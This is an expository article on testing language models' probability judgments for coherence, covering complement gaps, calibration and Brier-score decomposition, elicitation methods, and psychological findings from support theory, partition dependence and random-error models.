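# Testing language model probability judgments for coherence across complementary framings

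## Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A coherence test checks whether a language model's probability judgments about logically related events are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) gives an invented example in which a model assigns 0.5 to Trump winning the US presidency and 0.7 to someone other than Trump winning it. Exactly one of these events will happen, so the two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. The complement gap is the stated probability of an event plus that of its opposite, minus 1, which here is 0.2. This gap shows, even before the election result is known, that at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong.

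The two answers lack coherence. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced them all, though that distribution may still predict events badly. Calibration and accuracy, unlike coherence, depend on what happens. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Accuracy, for probability forecasts, usually means a low Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. People often confuse these three properties, and most disagreements about the worth of coherence tests are over which one a result concerns.

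### The rules behind the tests

The two Trump questions are framings of one matter, meaning descriptions of the same event, or of an event and its opposite, that should lead to matching probabilities. Four consequences of the probability axioms define "matching" in most tests. P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens.

- An event and its opposite sum to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Parts that exclude one another sum to the whole: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
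- A conjunction is no likelier than either part: P(A and B) ≤ P(A).
- The law of total probability: P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

The last rule is the least familiar. In one of their question sets, Paleka and colleagues pair two events: the global space industry's annual revenues exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Democrats hold a House majority after the 2026 midterms. Suppose a model gives the Democratic majority a probability of 0.6, and gives the revenue event a probability of 0.10 if Democrats hold the majority and 0.05 if they don't. These three answers imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08 for the revenue event, so a direct answer of 0.15 would contradict them.

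Recent models follow some of these rules much more easily than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on 50 conjunction-rule items and found no violations in three of them and a highest violation rate of 10%. The law of total probability is harder when the model has to infer the dividing event from evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as a news source's past reports. He asked for the probability of a claim, and also for the probabilities needed to compute it, such as how likely the source is to be careful and how likely the claim is if so. The direct and computed answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference was equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%.

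Tests of coherence measure the size of a violation, because almost every set of probabilities would fail a pass-or-fail test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the measured sets were exactly coherent, whatever the model and subject. The nearest coherent set was usually close, with a median adjustment of 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities and 6.2 for the definitions of words. To compare the sizes of violations across different rules, some researchers use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which shows that incoherent probabilities expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens.

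### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model can generate a probability as text, such as "70%", much as a person would state one. This is one of three common ways to obtain a probability from a model.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to state one. Potash, for instance, asks for a single probability between 0 and 1 as the final answer. A second way is to read token probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can therefore ask a yes/no question, look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply, and rescale them to sum to 1. The third way is to sample the same question many times with some randomness switched on and use the share of replies that agree on an answer as its probability.

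A model can do well on one of coherence, calibration and accuracy and poorly on another. Its measured coherence also depends on how its probabilities are obtained. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. For the same pairs, the sums were off by 0.293 on average with first-token probabilities and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities as numbers. Comparing the coherence of two models therefore means little if the testers used a different method for each.

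Each method can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tried all three on one Qwen reasoning model in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, with 16 sampled answers per question. Sampled shares for the answers to a single question always sum to 1, so checking the sum cannot reveal incoherence, but checks across questions can. Matta and colleagues took questions that need two steps and compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, once it had the answer to the first. The second step alone can only be easier, so confidence on the whole question should not be higher. Sampled confidence broke this rule in 31% of cases, though some of these are probably noise, since a share out of 16 can easily be off by a tenth. Stated numbers broke it in only 4.9% of cases, because the model claimed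 near-certainty about almost everything, which left little room for one number to exceed the other.

The choice between stated numbers, token probabilities, and sampling depends on access and on the kind of question. Companies that sell models through an interface often hide the token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *Confidence Bench*, 2026), and a stated number is then the easiest to get. Complement tests on forecasts, Potash's test of total probability, and the betting scores of Paleka and colleagues all use stated numbers. Token probabilities appear mainly in complement tests on open-weight models. Sampling suits questions of fact, where one can count how often the model gives the same answer.

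Testers also choose between separate elicitation, with each question in its own session, and joint elicitation, where the model's context includes the other questions or its earlier answers. Potash uses separate elicitation, as do Paleka and colleagues. Matta and colleagues argue, in effect, that a single distribution should cover all the questions even across sessions, because they all concern the same world. This responds to the possible objection that contradictions should not count against a model without access to its other answers. Matta and colleagues add that a violation could come from incoherent beliefs or from a readout that distorts coherent ones. Either cause is a problem for someone who only wants to use the numbers.

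### Calibration and the parts of the Brier score

Measuring calibration requires known outcomes for many forecasts. The usual procedure sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference across bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

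Calibration is useful because it lets us predict totals. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) observes that calibrated forecasts reveal how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. This is enough for an insurer, but not much help to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

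The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by misreporting.

The same algebra splits the score into parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster said p, and let q now be the fraction of those events that happened. The average squared error in this bin is

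q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the bin's calibration error. The second remains even when calibration is perfect. Let b be the base rate, the share of all events in the question set that happened. Averaged over the bins, the second term equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)². So

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Resolution is the average of (q − b)², and it grows as the forecaster gets better at separating events that happen from events that do not. Outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b), a property of the questions alone. It peaks at 0.25, when half the events happen. (Much of the literature calls the first part "reliability", confusingly, since a low value is the good one.)

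The components of a Brier score can move in different directions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested older Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and split the Brier score of Claude Opus forecasts into its components. The score fell from 0.207 on events up to the end of 2024, which the model might have read about in training, to 0.193 on events from mid-2025 onwards, an apparent improvement. Calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012, but resolution worsened, falling from 0.048 to 0.034. The overall score improved mainly because outcome uncertainty fell from 0.233 to 0.215, as the later questions had a more lopsided base rate. The model's lead over a forecaster who always states the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so these figures illustrate the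 arithmetic better than they establish a trend.

When several models answer the same questions, outcome uncertainty is the same for all of them, so differences in their Brier scores come from calibration error and resolution combined. A model that knows more about the world will have higher resolution, and therefore a better score, even if its calibration is no better. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one open-weight model with different scoring rules as the reward. The copies trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score had nearly equal Brier scores (0.1648 and 0.1653), but the second copy's expected calibration error was about a quarter lower (0.0434 against 0.0568). The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the ranking of the rules may not hold up, but two models can evidently have similar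 Brier scores and different calibration errors. If more coherent models have better Brier scores, as Paleka and colleagues found for some checks, the reason could be that well-informed models are also more coherent, so showing a link between coherence and calibration requires measuring calibration itself.

Many published studies skip this step. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank 15 models by Brier score and call the top one the best-calibrated. Their benchmark adds to the problem by defining the "event" as the model's own answer being right, so even the outcome uncertainty differs between models. That uncertainty is about 0.143 for a model that is right 82.7% of the time, as their most accurate one was, and 0.25 for a model that is right half the time. The more accurate model therefore has a large advantage in Brier score before its confidence is considered.

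### Four forecasters

An artificial example shows how much coherence and calibration can differ. A forecaster answers two questions about each candidate in ten three-candidate elections: will this candidate win, and will someone else win? The correct answer is yes for exactly thirty of the sixty questions, whoever wins, because each race has one winner and two losers. The base rate is therefore one half, and outcome uncertainty is 0.25.

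| Forecaster | This candidate wins | Someone else wins | Coherent | Calibrated | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a candidate who loses | 1 for that candidate, 0 for the others | 0 for that candidate, 1 for the others | yes | no | 0.444 | 0.028 | 0.667 |
| States the base rate for every question | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Treats the candidates as equals | 1/3 | 2/3 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.028 | 0.222 |
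| Says 0.9 to everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | no | 0.160 | 0 | 0.410 |

The first forecaster passes every possible coherence test but has the worst score in the table, well behind the one that answers 0.9 to every question. The second is perfectly calibrated, but it gives each of the three candidates in a race a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A complement test would miss this error because the probabilities that a candidate wins and doesn't win, 0.5 and 0.5, sum to 1. A test would have to add the probabilities of all three candidates to detect it.

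The complement test does catch the same habit when the scored questions all use the same framing. If a benchmark contains only the thirty questions about a candidate winning, the base rate is one third, and a forecaster who answers 1/3 to everything is again perfectly calibrated. It also answers 1/3 to the opposite questions, which gives a complement gap of −1/3. Two thirds of those opposite events come true, so the forecaster is miscalibrated on them. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a forecaster and a question set together, and a benchmark that uses one framing leaves the other untested.

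Averaged over many pairs, the complement gap equals the average overestimate on the events plus the average overestimate on their opposites. If the average gap is not zero, the forecasts must be too high or too low on average in at least one of the two framings. If the gaps cancel out across pairs, the forecasts may be neither too high nor too low on average in either framing.

The third forecaster is coherent and calibrated but knows nothing about politics. A rival with some knowledge might give one favourite in each race a probability of 0.6 and the other candidates 0.2 each. If the favourites win six of the ten races, the rival is exactly as coherent and calibrated as the third forecaster, but its Brier score is 0.187 instead of 0.222, entirely because of its better resolution.

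### Checking answers when nobody knows the truth

Software engineers have used metamorphic testing since the late 1990s to check a program's outputs against each other. A tester who does not know the correct output for one input may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Researchers later applied this method to machine learning, mostly where a correct answer existed but was hard to get.

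Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested models for consistency on tasks where people cannot supply the correct answer. They gave Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, along with rotated and mirrored copies. Rotating or mirroring such a position makes no difference to the game, yet the engine's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases the model switched from refusing bail to granting it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

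Most tests in this field derive from the forecasting part of the study by Fluri and colleagues. It used 175 pairs of a question and its negation, none due to resolve before 2025. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4, both now long out of date. GPT-4 improved less on a harder check that used Bayes' rule to link four answers, failing badly in 58.8% of cases, against 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fluri and colleagues also asked the models identical questions four times to see whether randomness could explain the contradictions between paraphrases. It accounted for less than a fifth of the large ones.

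A coherence violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing the test does not prove that any answer is right, as the first forecaster in the table shows. The researchers acknowledge this asymmetry.

The approach is most attractive for forecasts that resolve years ahead. Testing a model on past questions with known outcomes requires knowing what was in its training data, and some kinds of event offer hardly any past questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about pandemics before 2020. They generated 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028 and combined them into 3,000 sets of logically related questions, which anyone could score for coherence on the day of release. They acknowledge that a forecaster can cheat by answering 50% to everything, which passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability. They expect that passing many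 different checks at once would be hard without a consistent picture of the world, and in the three-candidate race, one more check is enough to detect this strategy.

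## Support theory: how the description of an event changes its judged probability

Psychologists found contradictions of this kind in people long before anyone tested a language model for them. The best-known explanation is support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994). Standard probability theory attaches probabilities to events, but Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach them to descriptions of events, called hypotheses. People can then assign different probabilities to two hypotheses that describe the same event.

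### Support and the formula

In the theory, a person always judges one hypothesis against another. The focal hypothesis is the one in the question, and the alternative covers everything else that could happen. Each description calls some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is the description's support, written s. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is A's share of the total support:

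P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) say that support can reflect data, such as a homicide rate, or just an impression, such as how closely a student's personality fits the stereotype of an engineer.

The theory's second part concerns unpacking, which means replacing a general description with a list of the specific ways the event could happen. "Homicide" is a packed description, and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" is an unpacked description of the same event. If A₁ and A₂ are parts of A that exclude one another and together make up the whole of it, the theory assumes that

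s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Unpacking therefore raises support or leaves it unchanged, but the list never has more support than its parts have combined when people judge them separately. According to Koehler and colleagues, a list might raise support because it can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make those they already knew about more prominent.

Suppose "the flight arrives late" has a support of 6 and "the flight arrives on time" has a support of 4. The judged probabilities are 6/10 = 0.60 and 4/10 = 0.40. If the first description becomes "the flight arrives late, because of the weather or for some other reason", and its support rises to 8, the probability of a late arrival rises to 8/12 = 0.67 and the probability of an on-time arrival falls to 0.33.

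Both pairs sum to 1, so the complement gap is zero before and after the change. This person would pass a complement test both times, although the new wording moved the answer by seven percentage points. Under the formula, each pair sums to 1 whatever the supports are, because swapping the focal hypothesis and the alternative leaves the denominator at s(A) + s(B), which is also the sum of the two numerators.

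The parts can also be judged one at a time. Suppose "late because of the weather" has a support of 5 and "late for some other reason" has a support of 4. The alternative to the first part is the second part or an on-time arrival, which has a support of at most 4 + 4 = 8, so the first part's judged probability is at least 5/13 = 0.38. Likewise, the second part's is at least 4/13 = 0.31. The two sum to at least 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the list and 0.60 for the packed description. This pattern is called subadditivity when the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts, as it is here, and superadditivity when it is greater.

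### Experiments on parts and wholes

An experiment older than support theory inspired much of this work. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a full diagram with seven branches, while others saw one with three of the branches removed, so that the missing causes now belonged under "all other problems".

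| Cause | Full diagram | Shortened diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not listed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | not listed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

In the full diagram, people gave a total of 46.8% to "all other problems" and the three causes missing from the shortened diagram. "All other problems" should have received the same 46.8% in the shortened diagram, but people gave it only 14.0% and divided most of the rest among the causes they could see. Car mechanics did somewhat better. They gave about 22% to the catch-all category when it included the missing causes, and 44% to the same causes when the diagram listed them separately.

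The percentages in each diagram sum to 100, apart from rounding, so neither group contradicted itself. The framing effect appears only when the two groups are compared. Similarly, if a language model answers a full list of options in one session and makes its answers add up, any framing effect will appear only when that session is compared with one that describes the options differently.

Tversky and Koehler found subadditivity when they asked separate questions about causes of death in the United States. On average, people put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and some other natural cause at 33%. These add up to 73%, but other participants put the probability of natural causes as a whole at only 58%. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies (how many deaths have a given cause) instead of the probability for a single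 death.

Tversky and Koehler also tested whether judgments add up to more than 100% even when the question itself carries no information. A participant asked about a particular cause of death might reasonably infer that it is common. To rule this out, they had participants take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. Participants had no reason to think the researcher had chosen the digit, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to well over 100%.

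Expertise doesn't remove the effect either. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to physicians and asked for the probabilities of various diagnoses. One group saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", to which it gave 50% on average. For a second group, the list contained three more diagnoses. Those three and the remaining "none of the above" received 69%, although they covered the same ground as the first group's 50%. In another of their experiments, each physician judged one of four possible outcomes for a hospital patient:

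- dying during this stay in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living between one and ten years: 55%
- living more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these will happen, but the average answers total 164%.

Options traders work with probabilities for a living, so they are a harder test of the theory. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked 32 professionals about the closing price of Microsoft shares on a future date. When the researchers divided the possible prices into four ranges, the traders' probabilities typically added up to about 1.5. With two ranges, the sum was about 0.98. As the formula predicts, the traders would have passed a complement test but failed a four-part test on the same share price.

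These experiments mix two possible sources of subadditivity, which Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) separated in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*. The original theory assumed that the support for a list equals the total support for its parts judged separately, so the whole effect had to come from the step between the packed description and the list. Rottenstreich and Tversky found that subadditivity can also arise between the list and its separately judged parts. People judged "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" more likely than "homicide", but their separate judgments of the two kinds of homicide could add up to more than their judgment of the list. Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested that people sometimes merge the items on a list back into one general idea, or start from one item and add too little for the others. The second inequality in the assumption above comes from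 this work. Because either step can produce subadditivity, a tester who compares a packed description only with the sum of its parts can't tell which step produced the difference.

### Evidence that favours every option

The formula would be hard to refute if researchers could only infer support from the probabilities it is meant to explain, so Koehler and colleagues measured support separately. They asked 115 Stanford students and staff to imagine students who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each question, participants learned one course a student had taken and judged the probability that the student had a particular major. The instructions pointed out that giving one major 35% means giving the others a total of 65%. To avoid prompting people to make their answers add up, the researchers mixed the questions and changed the student's name each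 time. Only 7 of the 115 participants gave the four majors probabilities that totaled 100% or less.

Another 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics and Western Civilization averaged 7.3 and 6.5 across the four majors, while French Literature and Modern Physics averaged 2.8 and 2.0. The more closely related courses also produced higher total probabilities. In standard probability theory, the total must stay at 1 however good the evidence is, because anything that makes one major more likely must make another less likely. Support has no such limit, so a statistics course can seem like good evidence for economics when people are asked about economics, and also for psychology when they are asked about psychology.

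Koehler and colleagues explain the rising totals with a discount. When someone judges whether a student majors in economics, the alternative is "not economics", a packed description of the other three majors. Let w be the fraction of those majors' support that the packed description keeps. The judged probability is then

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))).

If w is 1, no support is discounted and the four probabilities sum to 1. If w is 0.5 and the four majors have equal support, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, for a total of 1.6. A constant w would give the same total for a statistics course as for a physics course, because multiplying every support by the same number does not change the result. Koehler and colleagues therefore let the discount depend on the focal hypothesis, with w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. The idea is that when the evidence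 for economics is strong, people examine the other majors less thoroughly.

With b = 0.05 and a support of 2 for every major, w is 0.9 and the total is 1.08. If every support rises to 8, w falls to 0.6 and the total rises to 1.43. The model fitted the data well in all five experiments, including one in which participants rated how suspicious each suspect in two crime stories seemed. Adding evidence against all the suspects raised the total probability of guilt, so a coherence test can give different results on the same question before and after a judge reads the case file. Brenner and Koehler (1999) later extended the analysis by dividing the support for a description into the contributions of its parts.

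### Details that lower a judgment

Unpacking does not always raise a judgment. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied how typical the listed examples were. A question about death from disease might list heart disease, cancer and stroke, which come to mind anyway, or the less typical pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis. Both lists ended with "or any other disease", so both described the same event as the packed question. Typical examples did not affect the judgments, and atypical ones lowered them.

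Naming an atypical example can lower an event's judged probability, which contradicts the assumption that a list has at least as much support as the general description. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people understand a category through its typical members. Someone who reads "disease" already thinks of cancer, so mentioning cancer adds little. Mentioning cirrhosis instead draws attention to a rare cause of death, and the words "any other disease" don't fully bring the common causes back to mind.

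Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found another way that detail can lower a judgment. In six studies, unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. A longer description is harder to process, and Redden and Frederick argue that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. On this account, listing details can raise a judgment by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it can also lower the judgment by making the description harder to process. The reminder has little effect when people would have thought of the details anyway.

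The choice of examples can help explain the different results from the fault trees and the disease lists. The shortened car diagram left out the starting system and the ignition, which are common causes of trouble. Sloman and colleagues' atypical lists named causes that account for few deaths and left the common ones in the catch-all category. In a language model test, unpacking the same event could likewise raise, lower or not change its judged probability, depending on the examples listed. A test with only one list per event can't separate the effect of unpacking from the effect of the examples.

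### Opposites that do not sum to 1

Support theory's prediction about complements is stricter than its prediction about parts. An event and its opposite should sum to exactly 1, and in many experiments they do on average. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe this as a reliable finding, but they object that unpacking doesn't explain it and that Tversky and Koehler had to assume it separately. The objection is fair, since the sum of 1 is built into the formula. (Costello and Watts derive both this result and subadditivity from random errors in memory.)

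Asking for a numerical probability may also help make people's judgments of an event and its opposite sum to 1. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) argues that this request makes people divide a 100-point scale between the two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to weigh the evidence for both sides equally. On this view, people's feelings of certainty about an event and its opposite may be out of balance even when their numbers sum to 1.

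*A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) reports that the judged probabilities of two opposite possibilities can sum to less than 1. It used questions most people know very little about, such as whether gasoline or alcohol has the higher freezing point. Some people judged the probability of one possibility and others judged the opposite, and the two average probabilities summed to less than 1. A natural explanation is that people in both groups look mainly for evidence in favour of the possibility they were asked about, find almost none, and answer with a low number.

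Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the judged probabilities of two opposites sometimes summed to more than 1 and sometimes to less. They conclude that people treat the focal hypothesis and the alternative asymmetrically, and they extend support theory to allow for this. In the original formula, a description has the same support whether it is the focal hypothesis or the alternative. If its support depends on its role, the denominators for the two judgments can differ, and the sum can be above or below 1.

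The largest of these complement studies, *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024), had a final sample of 1,162 people in the United States, surveyed just before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant made 78 judgments about Biden or Trump winning the popular vote in single states and combinations of two states, drawn from either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Participants answered with a slider from 0% to 100% that always started at 50%.

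Huang and colleagues found that 72.1% of the complementary sums they calculated were above 1. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation for the single-state questions, because participants answered all of those together at the start. The slider probably did not cause the excess either, since answers that stay near 50% sum to about 1. Other candidates do not explain the excess, because any chance of one winning a state should push the sum for Biden and Trump below 1. The participants were not especially careful reasoners, though. They judged 59.4% of the "and" combinations more likely than at least one of the two events in them, and people with lower scores on a short reasoning test made this mistake more often.

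The result may not refute support theory's prediction, because the questions did not use explicit negation. Participants judged "Trump wins Ohio" and "Biden wins Ohio", but not "Trump loses Ohio". Huang and colleagues suggest that naming the two candidates might have had an effect similar to unpacking. For example, suppose that each candidate's victory has a support of 5 when the question names it, but the unnamed alternative, "Trump does not win", has only 80% of Biden's support, or 4. The formula then gives Trump a probability of 5/9 = 0.56. If the same happens to Biden, the two probabilities sum to 1.11, with a complement gap of 0.11.

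Huang and colleagues prefer the explanation that people generally overestimate when they turn a sense of likelihood into a number. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations because the survey had no "Trump loses Ohio" condition. A study could distinguish between them by asking about each candidate both winning and losing. If the excess came only from naming a rival, it should disappear when people judge Trump winning and Trump losing, whereas a general tendency to overestimate should affect that pair too.

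### The pull toward equal shares

The judged probability of an event may also depend on how the possibilities are divided, which Fox and Clemen (2005) call partition dependence. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, they argue that people dividing probability among a list of options start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The starting share is 25% with four options and about 14% with seven.

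They found this bias in five studies, with both separate events and numerical quantities divided into ranges. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Numerical ranges are a useful case because reminders can hardly explain the result. Everyone knows that a price between 80 and 100 could be between 80 and 90, so splitting the range in two adds an option to the list without bringing a forgotten possibility to mind.

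A simple version of the idea mixes a person's real belief with an equal share. If v is the weight on the equal share and n is the number of options, then

judged probability = (1 − v) × belief + v × (1/n).

A simple pull toward equal shares cannot be the only cause of the change between the two car diagrams. In the full diagram, the three causes that were later removed and "all other problems" made up four of the seven branches, an equal share of 57%. In the shortened diagram, "all other problems" covered all of these as one branch of four, an equal share of 25%. The pull toward equal shares could therefore lower the answer by at most 32 percentage points, and only if people ignored their beliefs entirely. The answer fell by almost 33 points, from 46.8% to 14.0%, yet people clearly did use their beliefs, since they gave the battery five times as much probability as vandalism in the full diagram.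 Some of the change probably came from people forgetting the causes that the shortened diagram left out.

The same equation produces subadditivity when people judge options one at a time. A question about a single price range has two possible answers, in the range or outside it, so judgments are pulled toward one half. Suppose a trader believes that each of four ranges has a 25% chance, and that v is 0.5. The trader then says 37.5% for each range, and the total is 1.5, as in the study by Fox, Rogers and Tversky. For one range and its opposite, the answers are 37.5% and 62.5%, which sum to 1. Support theory makes the same prediction for this experiment, but its explanation relies on evidence being lost from the packed alternative, which the pull toward equal shares does not require.

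The equal-shares and reminding explanations make different predictions when the list of options changes but the evidence does not. Adding a familiar option or splitting a numerical range should mainly affect people who lean toward giving each option an equal share. If people need reminding, the main effect should come from naming an important possibility they had overlooked. The distinction also applies to language models, because prompts often supply a list of options and the prompt writer chooses its length.

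### Predictions for any judge

The formula describes answers without assuming that human memory produced them, so researchers can apply it to a language model. The table compares the formula's predictions with those for a coherent judge.

| Change in the question | Coherent judge | Support theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the event, then its opposite, with the same two descriptions | The sum is 1 | The sum is 1 |
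| Ask about two named rivals, one at a time, when one of them must win | The sum is 1 | The sum is 1 or more |
| Replace the event with a list of ways it could happen | No change | The probability rises or stays the same |
| Replace the opposite with a list of ways it could happen | No change | The event's probability falls or stays the same |
| Judge each part of the event separately and add the answers | The sum equals the whole | The sum is at least as high as the probability of the list |
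| Divide all the possibilities into more parts and judge each one separately | The sum stays at 1 | The sum tends to rise |

The second row matters for anyone who writes negation questions. The exact negation of "Will the Democrats hold a House majority?" is "Will the Democrats fail to hold a House majority?" The question "Will the Republicans hold a House majority?" names a rival instead, though it looks like the opposite. Support theory predicts a zero gap for the exact negation and allows a positive gap for the rival. A tester who mixes the two kinds may find an average gap that comes mostly from wording.

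A negative gap would count against the original formula in either case, as would a packed description that gets a higher probability than its list. People produce negative gaps when they know very little about the subject, and they give the packed description a higher probability when the list contains unusual examples. A careful test should therefore vary how much the judge knows and how typical the examples are, because an average over all questions could hide effects in opposite directions.

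We also can't infer much about the rest of the table from success on the complement test. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the election questions of Huang and colleagues, with profiles that matched the human participants. The model's complementary probabilities summed almost perfectly to 1, far closer than people's. Under support theory, its probabilities could still shift by any amount when an event is unpacked, as in the flight example. To detect such a shift, a tester has to change the description of the event itself and ask again in a separate session.

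## How random error can look like a framing effect

People and language models often give different answers to an identical question, so a judged probability can change between sessions even when the wording doesn't. Averaging many answers may not remove the effect of this random error, because it can also shift the averages. It can make the average probabilities for the parts of an event add up to more than the average for the whole event.

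### A coherent judge who misreads memories

Costello and Watts imagine a judge who estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. Each memory has a correct label, "rain" or "no rain", and the judge misreads either label with the same small probability d. Without the misreadings, the judge's estimates would be coherent.

Let p be the true share of rainy days in memory. The judge counts a fraction 1 − d of the rainy days and wrongly adds a fraction d of the dry ones, so the average answer is

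(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 0.1, a true share of 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average, 0.95 becomes 0.86, and 0.5 stays the same. When rain is rare, the errors don't cancel out because the judge has many more dry days to misread as rainy than rainy days to misread as dry.

The opposite event has a true share of 1 − p, so its average answer is (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d. The two averages add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1, so this judge passes a complement test on average, however high the error rate.

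Now divide all the possibilities into n parts that exclude one another. The true shares still sum to 1, but each answer brings its own d, and the total is

(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

With d = 0.1, five parts add up to 1.3 and ten parts to 1.8. The model produces the same subadditivity that support theory attributes to evidence lost from packed descriptions, even though the wording of the parts has no effect in it. Its formula is the same as the one for the pull toward equal shares, with a weight of 2d on a probability of one half, so a d of 0.25 fits the options traders' totals equally well.

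A constant error rate can't explain every framing result in psychology, though. It predicts the same total probability for four majors whatever course a student has taken, but Koehler and colleagues found higher totals for courses that seemed relevant to every major. It also can't produce an average sum above 1 for Biden and Trump, which the survey by Huang and colleagues found.

### Combinations that cancel the error

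Costello and Watts tested their model with combinations of answers that should equal zero under the rules of probability. Each answer contributes one d, with a plus or minus sign, so the error cancels out on average if there are as many pluses as minuses, but a single d remains if there is one extra plus.

They asked 68 students about the weather on a random day in Ireland, using nine pairs of events such as "cold" and "windy", and analysed the answers of 66. The last column gives the average results on a 100-point scale.

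| Combination of answers | Noise model | People |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.4 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.5 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.5 |
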